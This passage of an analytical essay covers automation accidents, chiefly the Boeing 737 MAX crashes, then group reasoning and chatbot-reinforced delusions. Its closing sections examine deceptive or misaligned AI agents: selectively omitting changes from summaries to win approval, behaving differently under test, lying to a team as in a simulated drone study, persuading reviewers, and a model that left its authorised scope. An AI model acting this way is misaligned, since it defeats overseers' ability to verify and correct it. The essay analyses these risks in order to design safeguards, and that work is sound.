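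Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how such confusion grows into an accident. It starts with a minor, recoverable disturbance, but a series of misjudgements and coordination failures makes the situation steadily worse. Woods and Sarter also credit cockpit automation with economic and safety benefits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX at three units of analysis

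On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after take-off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a tail surface that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, as measured by only one of the aircraft's two sensors. One activation could last about 10 seconds and move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The pilots could reverse this movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor reading was still high.

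An investigator who takes the pilots as the unit of analysis will find real shortcomings. The evening before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, cut off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. The captain on the accident flight countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that weaknesses in the crew's performance had already appeared in training. The Ethiopian crew did cut off the motor, but they left the engines at high thrust, and the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the motor back on, which also reactivated MCAS. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force,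 and that the report should have said so.

The pilots' shortcomings do not explain why two crews at different airlines met the same problem within five months. The Lion Air pilots also had little chance of recognising MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it.

If the unit of analysis is the software, MCAS did what its specification required. The Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, and MCAS responded as it should when the nose really is too high. Testing the program with the recorded sensor values would have found no fault. Dekker and Woods complain that people who count only the control software as the automation, and not its sensors and alerts, can claim that the automation never failed. But focusing on the software also helps identify the most direct remedy. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once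 per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

An investigator has to include the maker and the regulator to explain how such a specification got into service. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that the failure set off for the accident crews, which were the stick shaker (a stall warning that rattles the control column) and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude.

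A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. In 2016 the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the officials responsible did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful.

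Information was lost at the airline too. The crew that landed safely reported the disagreeing instruments in the aircraft's log but left out the stick shaker and the switches they had used to solve the problem. As with the refund setting, the most useful facts were missing from the record that the next people relied on. The alert for disagreeing sensors also did not work on about 80% of MAX aircraft.

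The largest unit of analysis explains the most here, because it accounts for both the untested specification and the pilots' lack of information. The remedy can be narrower. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, but comparing the two sensors would very probably have prevented both accidents even if nobody had corrected the other factors.

### Faults that spread from one automated system to another

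Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents in 2025, using a method they call automation-centred process tracing. According to Woods, the method involves following the automated systems through each event to find out how mismatches between the crew, the machines and the actual situation developed and how they were resolved.

Automated systems can hide each other's faults, and the connections between them can carry an isolated failure from one system to the next, as when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. These connections can also make supposedly independent backups fail together, in ways that are hard to see in such a complex system.

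The online shop could make this mistake in its database migration. Suppose the agent and a separate checking program both count the old orders with a query that fails to exclude cancelled ones. Both would find 1,500 orders awaiting dispatch in the old database, the same number as in the new one, although the correct number is 1,200. The engineer would think she had two independent checks, but both would have the same fault.

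Rayo and colleagues also found that automation can override a crew's attempts to recover, and that crews may be unable to tell which system controls what. Control can then return to them late and abruptly. Automation faults can also speed up events, leaving less time for diagnosis when it is hardest. Yet crews were central to resolving these faults, mainly by changing which automated systems were active. An airline that limited its pilots' ability to switch these systems because pilots sometimes make mistakes would also lose some of their recoveries.

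A larger set of accident reports gives a more balanced picture of automation. In an MIT thesis, Perez Gago (2025) examined how crews responded to system failures in reports from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer aircraft responded appropriately more often. Crews also responded better to electrical and hydraulic failures when they received alert messages, but the messages made little difference when the instruments or automatic flight systems failed. A study of 1990–2000 also found poor responses to those failures. This fits Rayo and colleagues' concern about complicated connections. The improvement in newer aircraft is only a correlation, and better training could also have contributed.

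### What counts as an automation failure

Researchers disagree about whether automation has failed if it follows its specification and the aircraft crashes. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue that the usual definitions are either too narrow or too broad. Narrow definitions count only a sudden loss of function, which excludes MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software, because it kept working. Broad definitions count any unexpected behaviour, which would include a correct action that surprises a badly trained operator.

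Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a definition that would help experimenters create realistic failures. They sorted the ways in which things go wrong into four groups, which the shop's agent can illustrate:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function | The copying program crashes |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs on bad input, with hidden flaws or outside its intended conditions | The copying command runs perfectly but leaves out the cancellations |
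| Interaction breakdown | The design hides a mode, goal or limit from the operator | The agent switches to the live database without showing it |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone misunderstands or misuses the automation, perhaps after poor training | The engineer thinks the agent checks refunds |

They called only the first three groups automation-induced. The journal published 15 commentaries, several of which objected to where they had drawn this line.

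Dekker and Woods analysed the Boeing 737 MAX and concluded that the main danger is powerful automation that gives little sign of what it is doing and acts on a wrong picture of the world. They wanted anyone deploying powerful automation to treat this as a top-level risk. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placed failures within a larger system of several people and machines. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Randall Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on whether displays show what the automation is doing, since accidents also happen when it works as designed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed an alternative classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), comparing automated processes with Rasmussen's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels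 of human behaviour.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand. She also worried that the wording might not protect operators from blame, even if nobody intended it to. Mica Endsley objected that nobody had shown operators respond differently to the different kinds of failure.

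Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a definition covering every bad outcome would be useless for experiments. They complained that Dekker and Woods tell vivid stories without producing testable ideas. The commentators Kanaan and Donmez gave good support to Skraaning and Jamieson's view of the state of research. They reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures, the group to which Skraaning and Jamieson assign the MAX accidents.

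Much of this dispute is about purpose. An experimenter needs a failure that a simulator can reproduce, while an accident investigator must look beyond the software. But the definition also affects what the field learns, because researchers learn little about crews fighting automation that is still running from an experiment that only switches it off. Endsley's objection is the most useful one because researchers can test it. They could give crews the same loss of information through an elementary failure and a systemic one, then compare how long crews take to diagnose each.

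### How a group can agree too soon

Errors can also arise because people communicate a great deal. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used a computer simulation to study how groups interpret ambiguous evidence. He represented each person as a small network of hypotheses. Compatible hypotheses strengthened each other and incompatible ones weakened each other, so each network settled on one coherent interpretation. He then linked the networks so that one member's confidence in a hypothesis raised the others' confidence in it.

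Without links between them, members reached different interpretations, depending on their initial leanings and the evidence they received. With strong links from the start, they quickly settled on the interpretation closest to their initial leanings, even when the evidence was against it. Such a group could be more resistant to contrary evidence than its members alone. If the members worked separately first, the group held more than one interpretation for longer, though it could have trouble agreeing.

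A much simpler calculation than his shows why timing matters. Three engineers are investigating an outage. Each has a score, which is positive if they blame the payment provider and negative if they blame a configuration error, the real cause. Each round, every engineer reads a log that lowers their score by 1. If they talk, each also adds the average of the other two scores from the previous round to their own.

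| Round | Working separately | Talking from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +3, +2, −1 | +3, +2, −1 |
| 1 | +2, +1, −2 | +2.5, +2.0, +0.5 |
| 2 | +1, 0, −3 | +2.8, +2.5, +1.8 |
| 4 | −1, −2, −5 | +6.4, +6.4, +6.2 |

Working separately, all three find the cause by round 4. If they talk from the start, all three blame the provider after one round and become more certain even as evidence against that diagnosis accumulates. They go wrong because each round they treat the others' opinions as new evidence, although those opinions already reflect their own from earlier rounds. If they worked separately for four rounds before talking, the same discussion would make them more confident in the right answer.

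Real people can ask a colleague for reasons, but neither the calculation nor Hutchins's links between the networks allow for this. Saying too little can also be fatal. Hutchins discusses a 1978 accident in which the captain of the US Coast Guard cutter Cuyahoga mistook an approaching freighter for a small vessel going the same way. The mate had read the freighter's lights correctly but said nothing, because he assumed the captain had read them correctly too. The captain turned across the freighter's path, and 11 people died.

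### Delusions that a person and a chatbot build together

Someone who confides a new idea to a chatbot exchanges many messages with it before looking at much evidence. In the philosophical analysis *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) uses distributed cognition to explain how this can lead to a "distributed delusion", her term for a false belief, memory or story about oneself that develops through the interaction between a person and an AI. The term covers more than clinical delusions.

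A chatbot can introduce an error. In Osler's example, a version of Otto relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot lists a museum that doesn't exist and shows him a generated picture of himself there. He may come to remember a visit that never happened, which goes further than a false belief about the city.

The error can also come from the person. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot service Replika. The chatbot accepted his claim to be a trained assassin and told him the plan was viable. Osler argues that Sarai served both as a tool for developing the plan and as something like another person, whose agreement made a private fantasy feel shared.

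In the outage calculation, a chatbot like this has no leaning of its own and returns the user's. If a user starts at +2 and meets evidence worth −1 each round, their score without the chatbot goes to +1, 0 and −1. If the chatbot also adds the user's score from the start of each round, the score goes to +3, +5 and +9.

Hutchins's networks each received some evidence, so any of them could in principle have corrected the others. But a chatbot usually gets its information about a user's life only from the user. Osler describes asking Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests a lawyer. Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve this, because no database records what her mother owns. But a chatbot can still ask why the user believes the story, or suggest talking to a relative, even when it can't check whether the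 story is true.

Osler relies on a court case and news reports, which cannot show how often this happens. Chail also had psychosis and heard voices, so nobody can say what he would have done without Sarai. Psychiatrists have long observed that patients often don't act on their delusions. Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have made the difference for Chail, but she calls this speculative. Her account explains how the plan could become more detailed and convincing, but a full explanation of the attack must also include his illness. A court sentenced Chail for treason, although in Osler's view the delusion was not his alone.

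### Whether a wider explanation excuses everyone

Critics can object that attributing an error to a whole system lets everyone in it blame somebody else. Boeing could blame the pilots, the pilots' airline could blame the manual, and the FAA could blame Boeing for withholding information. A company that caused harm might welcome an explanation that lists it as only one of nine factors.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

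A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows both dangers. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

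The operator chose to look at her phone, so wider causes do not excuse her completely. But Uber had replaced two-person crews with a single operator, despite the known limits of human vigilance. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Judging only the operator leaves out the people who made those decisions.

The best reply to the critics is that explaining a failure and assigning responsibility are separate tasks. An explanation covers whatever would have had to be different to prevent the harm. Responsibility depends on what people could have known, what they had the power to change and what others were entitled to expect of them. The shop's double refunds show how the answers can differ:

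| Who | Part in the explanation | What their responsibility depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Approved without opening the comparison | Whether the shop told her to open it and gave her time |
| Colleague | Told nobody about the correction | Whether the shop had a rule for recording changes |
| Scaffold's developer | Based approval on a three-line summary | Whether they knew that summaries had omitted changes before |
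| Manager | Allowed the agent to repair live systems | Whether anyone had tested what engineers would catch |

The AI agent is part of the explanation for the error, but the shop cannot hold it accountable as it could an employee. If the omission had served one of the agent's own goals, the shop would also have to ask what else the agent had left out.

Aviation separates the two tasks in principle. Under international rules, accident investigations exist to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame, which courts and regulators deal with separately. In practice the tasks affect each other. The NTSB and Ethiopia's investigators largely agreed about what MCAS did, but argued over whether the official cause should mention the crew. The crew worked for Ethiopia's national airline and the aircraft came from an American manufacturer, so both countries had a stake in the answer.

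The critics are right that a thorough explanation doesn't guarantee anyone will answer for the harm. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. But an investigation that looked only at the cockpit would have given the authorities no reason to examine Boeing.

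A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who answers for which risks, but the people it names also need control over those risks. A recruiter who oversees an agent's rejections of job applicants lacks that control if she has 30 seconds for each one and cannot change the agent's instructions. Her manager, who sets the time limit and can change the instructions, should answer for mistakes that nobody could catch in 30 seconds.

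## When the AI component may be misaligned or deceptive

The agent that repaired the online shop's checkout left the refund setting out of its summary. If the omission was an accident, the next one could involve any change, important or trivial. But if the agent tends to act in ways that get its proposals approved, it will mostly omit the changes that would have led an engineer to reject them.

### Faulty, misaligned and deceptive

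A faulty component fails at its task, and its failures serve no end. A misaligned component's behaviour tends towards ends that its developers and users did not intend. It may do this openly, for example by switching off the fraud check to get the checkout working and saying so in its report. A deceptive component gives people false beliefs selectively, where they further the end its behaviour tends towards. Deception in this sense is a pattern of behaviour, so the component doesn't have to know that it is lying. It doesn't have to be misaligned either, since a chatbot may hide a product's defects because its maker trained it to.

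A single omission can't distinguish a faulty agent from a deceptive one, but a large number of omissions might. Suppose the shop collects 200 repairs that each included one extra change, 100 of them harmless and 100 of a kind engineers usually refuse. A faulty agent might omit about ten of each from its summaries. An agent that omits two of the harmless changes and 30 of the objectionable ones is behaving deceptively, unless the objectionable changes were also more technical and so harder to summarise. An openly misaligned agent would omit few of either, but it would propose objectionable changes more often than its tasks require.

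Developers find unwanted tendencies even in models they had planned to release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

### What the methods take for granted

Hutchins, Hollnagel and Woods developed their methods by studying gyrocompasses, autopilots and control rooms. Such machines often fail, but people who study them can usually assume that displays show states without intent, that failures do not depend on who is watching, that checks fail independently, and that the parties mean to cooperate. Researchers in this tradition have questioned some of these assumptions. Klein and colleagues, for instance, wanted limits that a malicious agent could not escape. But Woods's warning about literal-minded machines concerns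 machines with a wrong model of the world, whereas a deceptive agent might have an accurate model of both the world and the person reading its output.

An airspeed dial can be wrong, but its error doesn't depend on what the pilot will do after reading it, so pilots can learn how dials fail and allow for it. An AI agent's report is different because it is also one of the agent's actions, and training may have shaped it by its effect on readers. Pilots face a similar problem when an attacker controls their displays. They have standard procedures for a reported fault, and an attacker who knows the procedures can use a false report to steer them. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Gontar and colleagues in which commercial pilots facing a cyberattack made more incorrect decisions, had a higher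 workload and trusted the system less. They responded to alarms as quickly as before, but a quick response doesn't help if the alarm is false.

A system can detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and applied full emissions control only then. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road with portable equipment. Volkswagen's software was designed to do this, but an AI model could acquire a similar pattern in training without anyone intending it. OpenAI, for example, cautioned that its long-running model might behave differently in a replay than in real use.

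The difference matters for how much a test proves. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs regardless of who is watching, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

so 300 clean tests are good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If the agent misbehaves only when a run appears to be real, even 3,000 clean tests are no evidence about real runs. The same problem affects joint activity testing. A tester can plot a reassuringly smooth curve for a nurse and an AI that behaves well throughout the test.

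### Two checks that miss the same cases

Suppose the shop has two checks on its agent's commands, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful commands get past both. If they miss exactly the same commands, 10% get past both, and the second check adds no protection.

Most pairs of checks lie somewhere between these extremes. When two checks have the same miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

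share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Both miss | Out of 1,000 harmful commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (the same cases) | 10% | 100 |

Each check has a 10% miss rate in every row, so measuring them separately can't show which row applies. The shop can find out by running the second check on the 100 commands that the first one missed. If the second check misses about ten of them, the two are close to independent. If it misses all 100, it adds nothing.

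Checks often miss the same problems because they share a model, a data source or a summary. Rayo and colleagues found such hidden connections between aircraft systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the simulated groups in Hutchins's book reached the same wrong conclusion when their members communicated too early. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical systems such as flight control. They write that if engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the design must include another component that compensates, such as a guard that checks the first one's actions while it runs. The company and government AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weak tests and on adjusting the AI model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They found no mention of compensating components in these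 frameworks.

A deceptive agent makes even the independent case less safe than it looks. The 1% is an average over the harmful commands the tester chose. An agent that tends towards commands that get through will produce a mix with more of the commands that both checks miss. The shop can't treat 1% as an upper limit if the checks affect the agent's behaviour.

### Partners that do not cooperate

Researchers often include cooperation in their definitions of human-AI teams. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, define human-AI collaboration as continuous joint work "toward common goals". By this definition, a person and a hostile agent are not collaborating, though they may look like a team. A deceptive agent can, however, meet a definition by O'Neill and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues also report. That definition requires only that there is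 at least one person and one agent, that their roles depend on each other, and that the agent has considerable independence.

The agreement to cooperate that Klein and colleagues describe fails when an agent is deceptive, because the agent benefits from appearing to keep it. The more the agent reports its progress and asks sensible questions, the less reason anyone has to check it.

Researchers who study trust commonly divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence (having motives that fit the team's goal). An agent's record of successful repairs is good evidence of its ability but much weaker evidence of its integrity or benevolence, because a hostile agent could build the same record and then act against the team when the stakes were high.

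### A teammate that misled its team

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and others tested how teams cope with a synthetic teammate that deceives them. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports on 22 teams that operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets on the ground. The two participants on each team, a navigator and a photographer, communicated by text with a pilot they believed was a computer program. The pilot was really a trained experimenter in another room, who imitated an earlier program's limited vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, split between two sessions a week or two apart.

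The experimenters introduced failures of three types. The frequencies come from the schedule in Cooke (2019), *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a set of conference slides:

| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do | Times per team | Overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | A display lost information | Get a good photograph within 400 seconds | 9 | 65% |
| Autonomy failure | The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate a need | Keep sending the correct information | 9 | 64% |
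| Malicious attack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Report it by chat | 1 | 41% |

The attack came in the last ten minutes of the last mission. During training, the experimenters had shown the navigator the forbidden location and explained that the team should raise the alarm if the aircraft headed there. Only nine of the 22 teams raised the alarm.

This doesn't prove that deception is harder to handle than other failures. With 22 teams and one attack each, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 61%. The attack also came in the last mission of a seven-hour session. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes that mission as the most challenging. The rates for the other failures are averages over nine missions. According to Cooke, teams got better over time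 at overcoming automation failures but worse at overcoming autonomy failures. A fairer comparison would use only the failures in the last mission.

The reports also differ on the number of teams. Demir and colleagues report 20 teams for what appears to be the same experiment, and Cooke's slides list 21 in one place and 22 in another. The figure of 20 may exclude the two teams that McNeese and colleagues left out when they sorted teams by performance.

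Demir and colleagues compare the messages of two teams in the last mission. Every member of the team that caught the attack communicated more often during each failure than the members of the other team. The other team had handled a display failure by talking more, but its members talked less during the next two failures, and the photographer may not have noticed the attack. Two teams can only illustrate the idea that talking helps, and members who have noticed a problem will also talk more because of it.

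Participants were already wary of the pilot. When asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on a teammate, their answers averaged 4.18 out of 5 for the pilot and 3.30 for each other. Yet 13 teams missed the attack. General suspicion seems to help little unless something prompts people to check a claim against the facts at the right moment.

The pilot lied about the destination, but the team could still find out from its own information that the aircraft was off its route. However, making that comparison was nobody's main job. Johnson, Demir and colleagues later studied two kinds of training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, using 30 teams of three, again with a confederate acting as the autonomous agent. Training people to match their trust to an agent's record should help when failures are frequent. It would probably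 help less with a pilot that lies once in ten missions, since its record is clean until then.

### Explanations that persuade

Unlike the misleading pilot, which could only deny where it was going, a current AI model can also give reasons for what it says. In 2025, Valdemar Danry and colleagues published an experiment in which an AI judged news headlines and explained its verdicts. Deceptive explanations changed participants' beliefs more often than honest ones did. Participants found an explanation less credible if its reasons did not logically support the verdict. This gives them some protection, but an explanation can be logical and still rest on a false premise.

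The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations compared AI models with human persuaders, including championship debaters. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation on a different topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

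The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

The AI's advantage apparently came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had further coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

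Participants could hardly tell when the claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These experiments did not test oversight. The AI was instructed to persuade, and the participants were judging public policies they often knew little about, whereas an engineer can check a configuration file. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned systems could persuade the people who audit them only as a concern others have raised. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but less so for oversight, because an engineer approves a repair within minutes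 of reading the agent's case for it.

The finding about volume suggests limiting how much an agent may write in support of a proposal. But engineers also need to see every change, and the checkout agent's three-line summary was too short to include the refund setting. A designer can meet both needs by having ordinary software list every change and limiting the agent to three lines of argument. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes engineers harder to mislead.

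### Whether the joint view hides the danger

Someone worried about misaligned AI can object to treating the engineer and the agent as one unit. Analysts who take the joint view judge each part by what the whole achieves, but a whole can perform very well while one of its parts is dangerous. Suppose engineers without an agent get 50 of 10,000 repairs wrong in a year, and engineers with an agent get 20 wrong. The joint system has improved, but the error count would be the same whether all 20 errors were ordinary slips or the agent had misled its engineer in five of them. In the second case, the good result depends on the agent continuing to mislead engineers only rarely, and the error count gives no reason to expect that it will.

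Defenders of the joint view can reply that this objection applies only to averages. Morey and Rayo plot performance against difficulty because an average hid the cases in which nurses followed misleading predictions. This is a fair reply, but plotting results by difficulty helps only if failures vary with difficulty, and a deceptive agent's failures may instead depend on opportunity. Hollnagel and Woods also deliberately left the inside of a joint system unspecified, so an investigator using their definition has nowhere to record a tendency that has not yet affected the results.

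The opposite position is that only the joint view can show whether a bad component can do any harm. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety belongs to a system in its surroundings, because that is where the hazards are. They point out that US aviation authorities certify whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. They blame some failures of complex systems on drawing the system boundary around only the equipment or the algorithm. On this view, whether a model is safe depends on what it is connected to. A hostile model can do little damage if it only proposes seating plans for a dinner, and a company can be ruined by misusing the answers of a well-behaved model.

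This is right about harm, but studying components is still necessary. A company often doesn't know everything its model will be connected to next year. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where customers will use it, and so can't do the hazard analysis for them. Thousands of companies may also use the same model. Each might see one odd repair and call it a slip, while the developer, looking at all of them, could find a pattern.

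### Studying the part, then assuming the worst of it

A two-level analysis can combine the two positions. In a component study, analysts examine the AI alone, across many tasks and with as few signs of a test as possible, to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. In a system study, they then assume that the component is hostile and work out what harm it could do in that particular arrangement, who would notice, and whether they would notice in time to prevent it.

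The system study is useful because it removes credit from any safeguard that depends on the component's honesty. For the checkout repair, this gives the following result:

| Safeguard | If the agent is merely faulty | If the agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | Reveals most unwanted changes | No credit |
| Approval by an engineer who reads only the summary | Stops what the summary reveals | No credit |
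| Review by another copy of the same model | Some credit | No credit |
| A list of changes that ordinary software makes from the files | Reveals every change in those files | The same, if the agent cannot alter the list or the software |
| A backup | Allows the shop to undo the repair | The same, if the agent cannot delete or change it |

The shop may have believed it had two checks that each missed 10% of harmful changes: the engineer's reading of the summary and an automated check on the files. If the agent were faulty and the misses were independent, 1% of harmful changes would get past both. But reading the summary doesn't protect against a hostile agent, so at least 10% would get past the automated check, the only one left. The engineer could restore much of the protection by reading the list of changes instead of the summary.

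A component study of the aircraft teams would have found no evidence of deception in the first nine missions, because the pilot did not lie in any of them. An analyst doing a system study would have started by assuming that the pilot might lie about its destination. The analyst would have found that the team could check the route independently, but relied on two busy people remembering to do it. A simple remedy would be an alarm that compares the aircraft's position with the forbidden area. The alarm would be useless if the pilot supplied the position, so the analyst would also have to trace where the position data came from.

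If a component study finds a dangerous tendency, that is strong evidence that the component is unsafe. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety, because the component may have behaved differently under test. A company therefore shouldn't use a clean result to justify an arrangement in which a hostile component could do serious and irreversible harm. It should change the arrangement or do without the component. If the component study does find a dangerous tendency, the company should redo the system study, because the analyst may not have considered that kind of harm.

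If nobody may rely on anything the agent writes, checking its work could take as long as doing it, but assuming the agent is hostile matters only where the possible harm is serious. For a product description, the worst outcome is an embarrassing text that somebody corrects the next day, so the analysis can stop there. For the refund settings, the shop needs the full list of changes. Most work lies between these cases, and the analysis doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable.

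Analysts can assume the AI is hostile when designing safeguards without asking staff to share that assumption, which addresses another objection, that suspicion spoils teamwork. McNeese and colleagues found that low-performing teams reported less trust in both the synthetic pilot and each other on several questions, but they couldn't tell whether low trust caused poor performance or resulted from it.

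The analysis is weakest against slow influence on people. A list of changes could not have protected the teacher who decided to found a company after eight months of encouragement from a chatbot, because no single event was wrong and no independent record contained the right answer. A system study could at least have shown that all her advice came through one channel, though not whether the advice was bad.

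### Instruments, records and channels

The system study will have safeguards left to count only if some instruments measure the process without going through the AI component. A program that counts orders in the old and new databases is such an instrument only if it runs its own query. If the agent writes the query, the count is just another report from the agent. Whoever installs an instrument therefore has to know both what it measures and who can change it. The official emissions test measured Volkswagen's exhaust correctly, but only in conditions that the software recognised, so the company's critics needed their own equipment.

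The records have to be detailed enough for an investigator to tell a fault from deception afterwards. To find out whether an agent's omissions are selective, the investigator needs the files it received, the summary it wrote, the version of the model, and what the engineer saw before deciding. Separate software should write these records as events happen, and the agent should have no permission to edit them. An agent's own account of its reasons may be a useful lead, but it needs independent confirmation.

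Independent channels need different methods and different people where possible. Bloomfield and Rushby report that critical industries require both technical and organisational independence between a system's developers and its verifiers, with stricter requirements for more critical systems. The shop can test its own channels by planting faults in a copy of its systems and measuring how many get past each check and how many get past both. Review also has to be fast enough for warnings to arrive while the shop can still act on them.

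People need a way to reach one another without going through the agent, as the navigator had when the aircraft went off course. The shop's accountants provided something similar, since they worked from payment records that the agent had neither written nor summarised.
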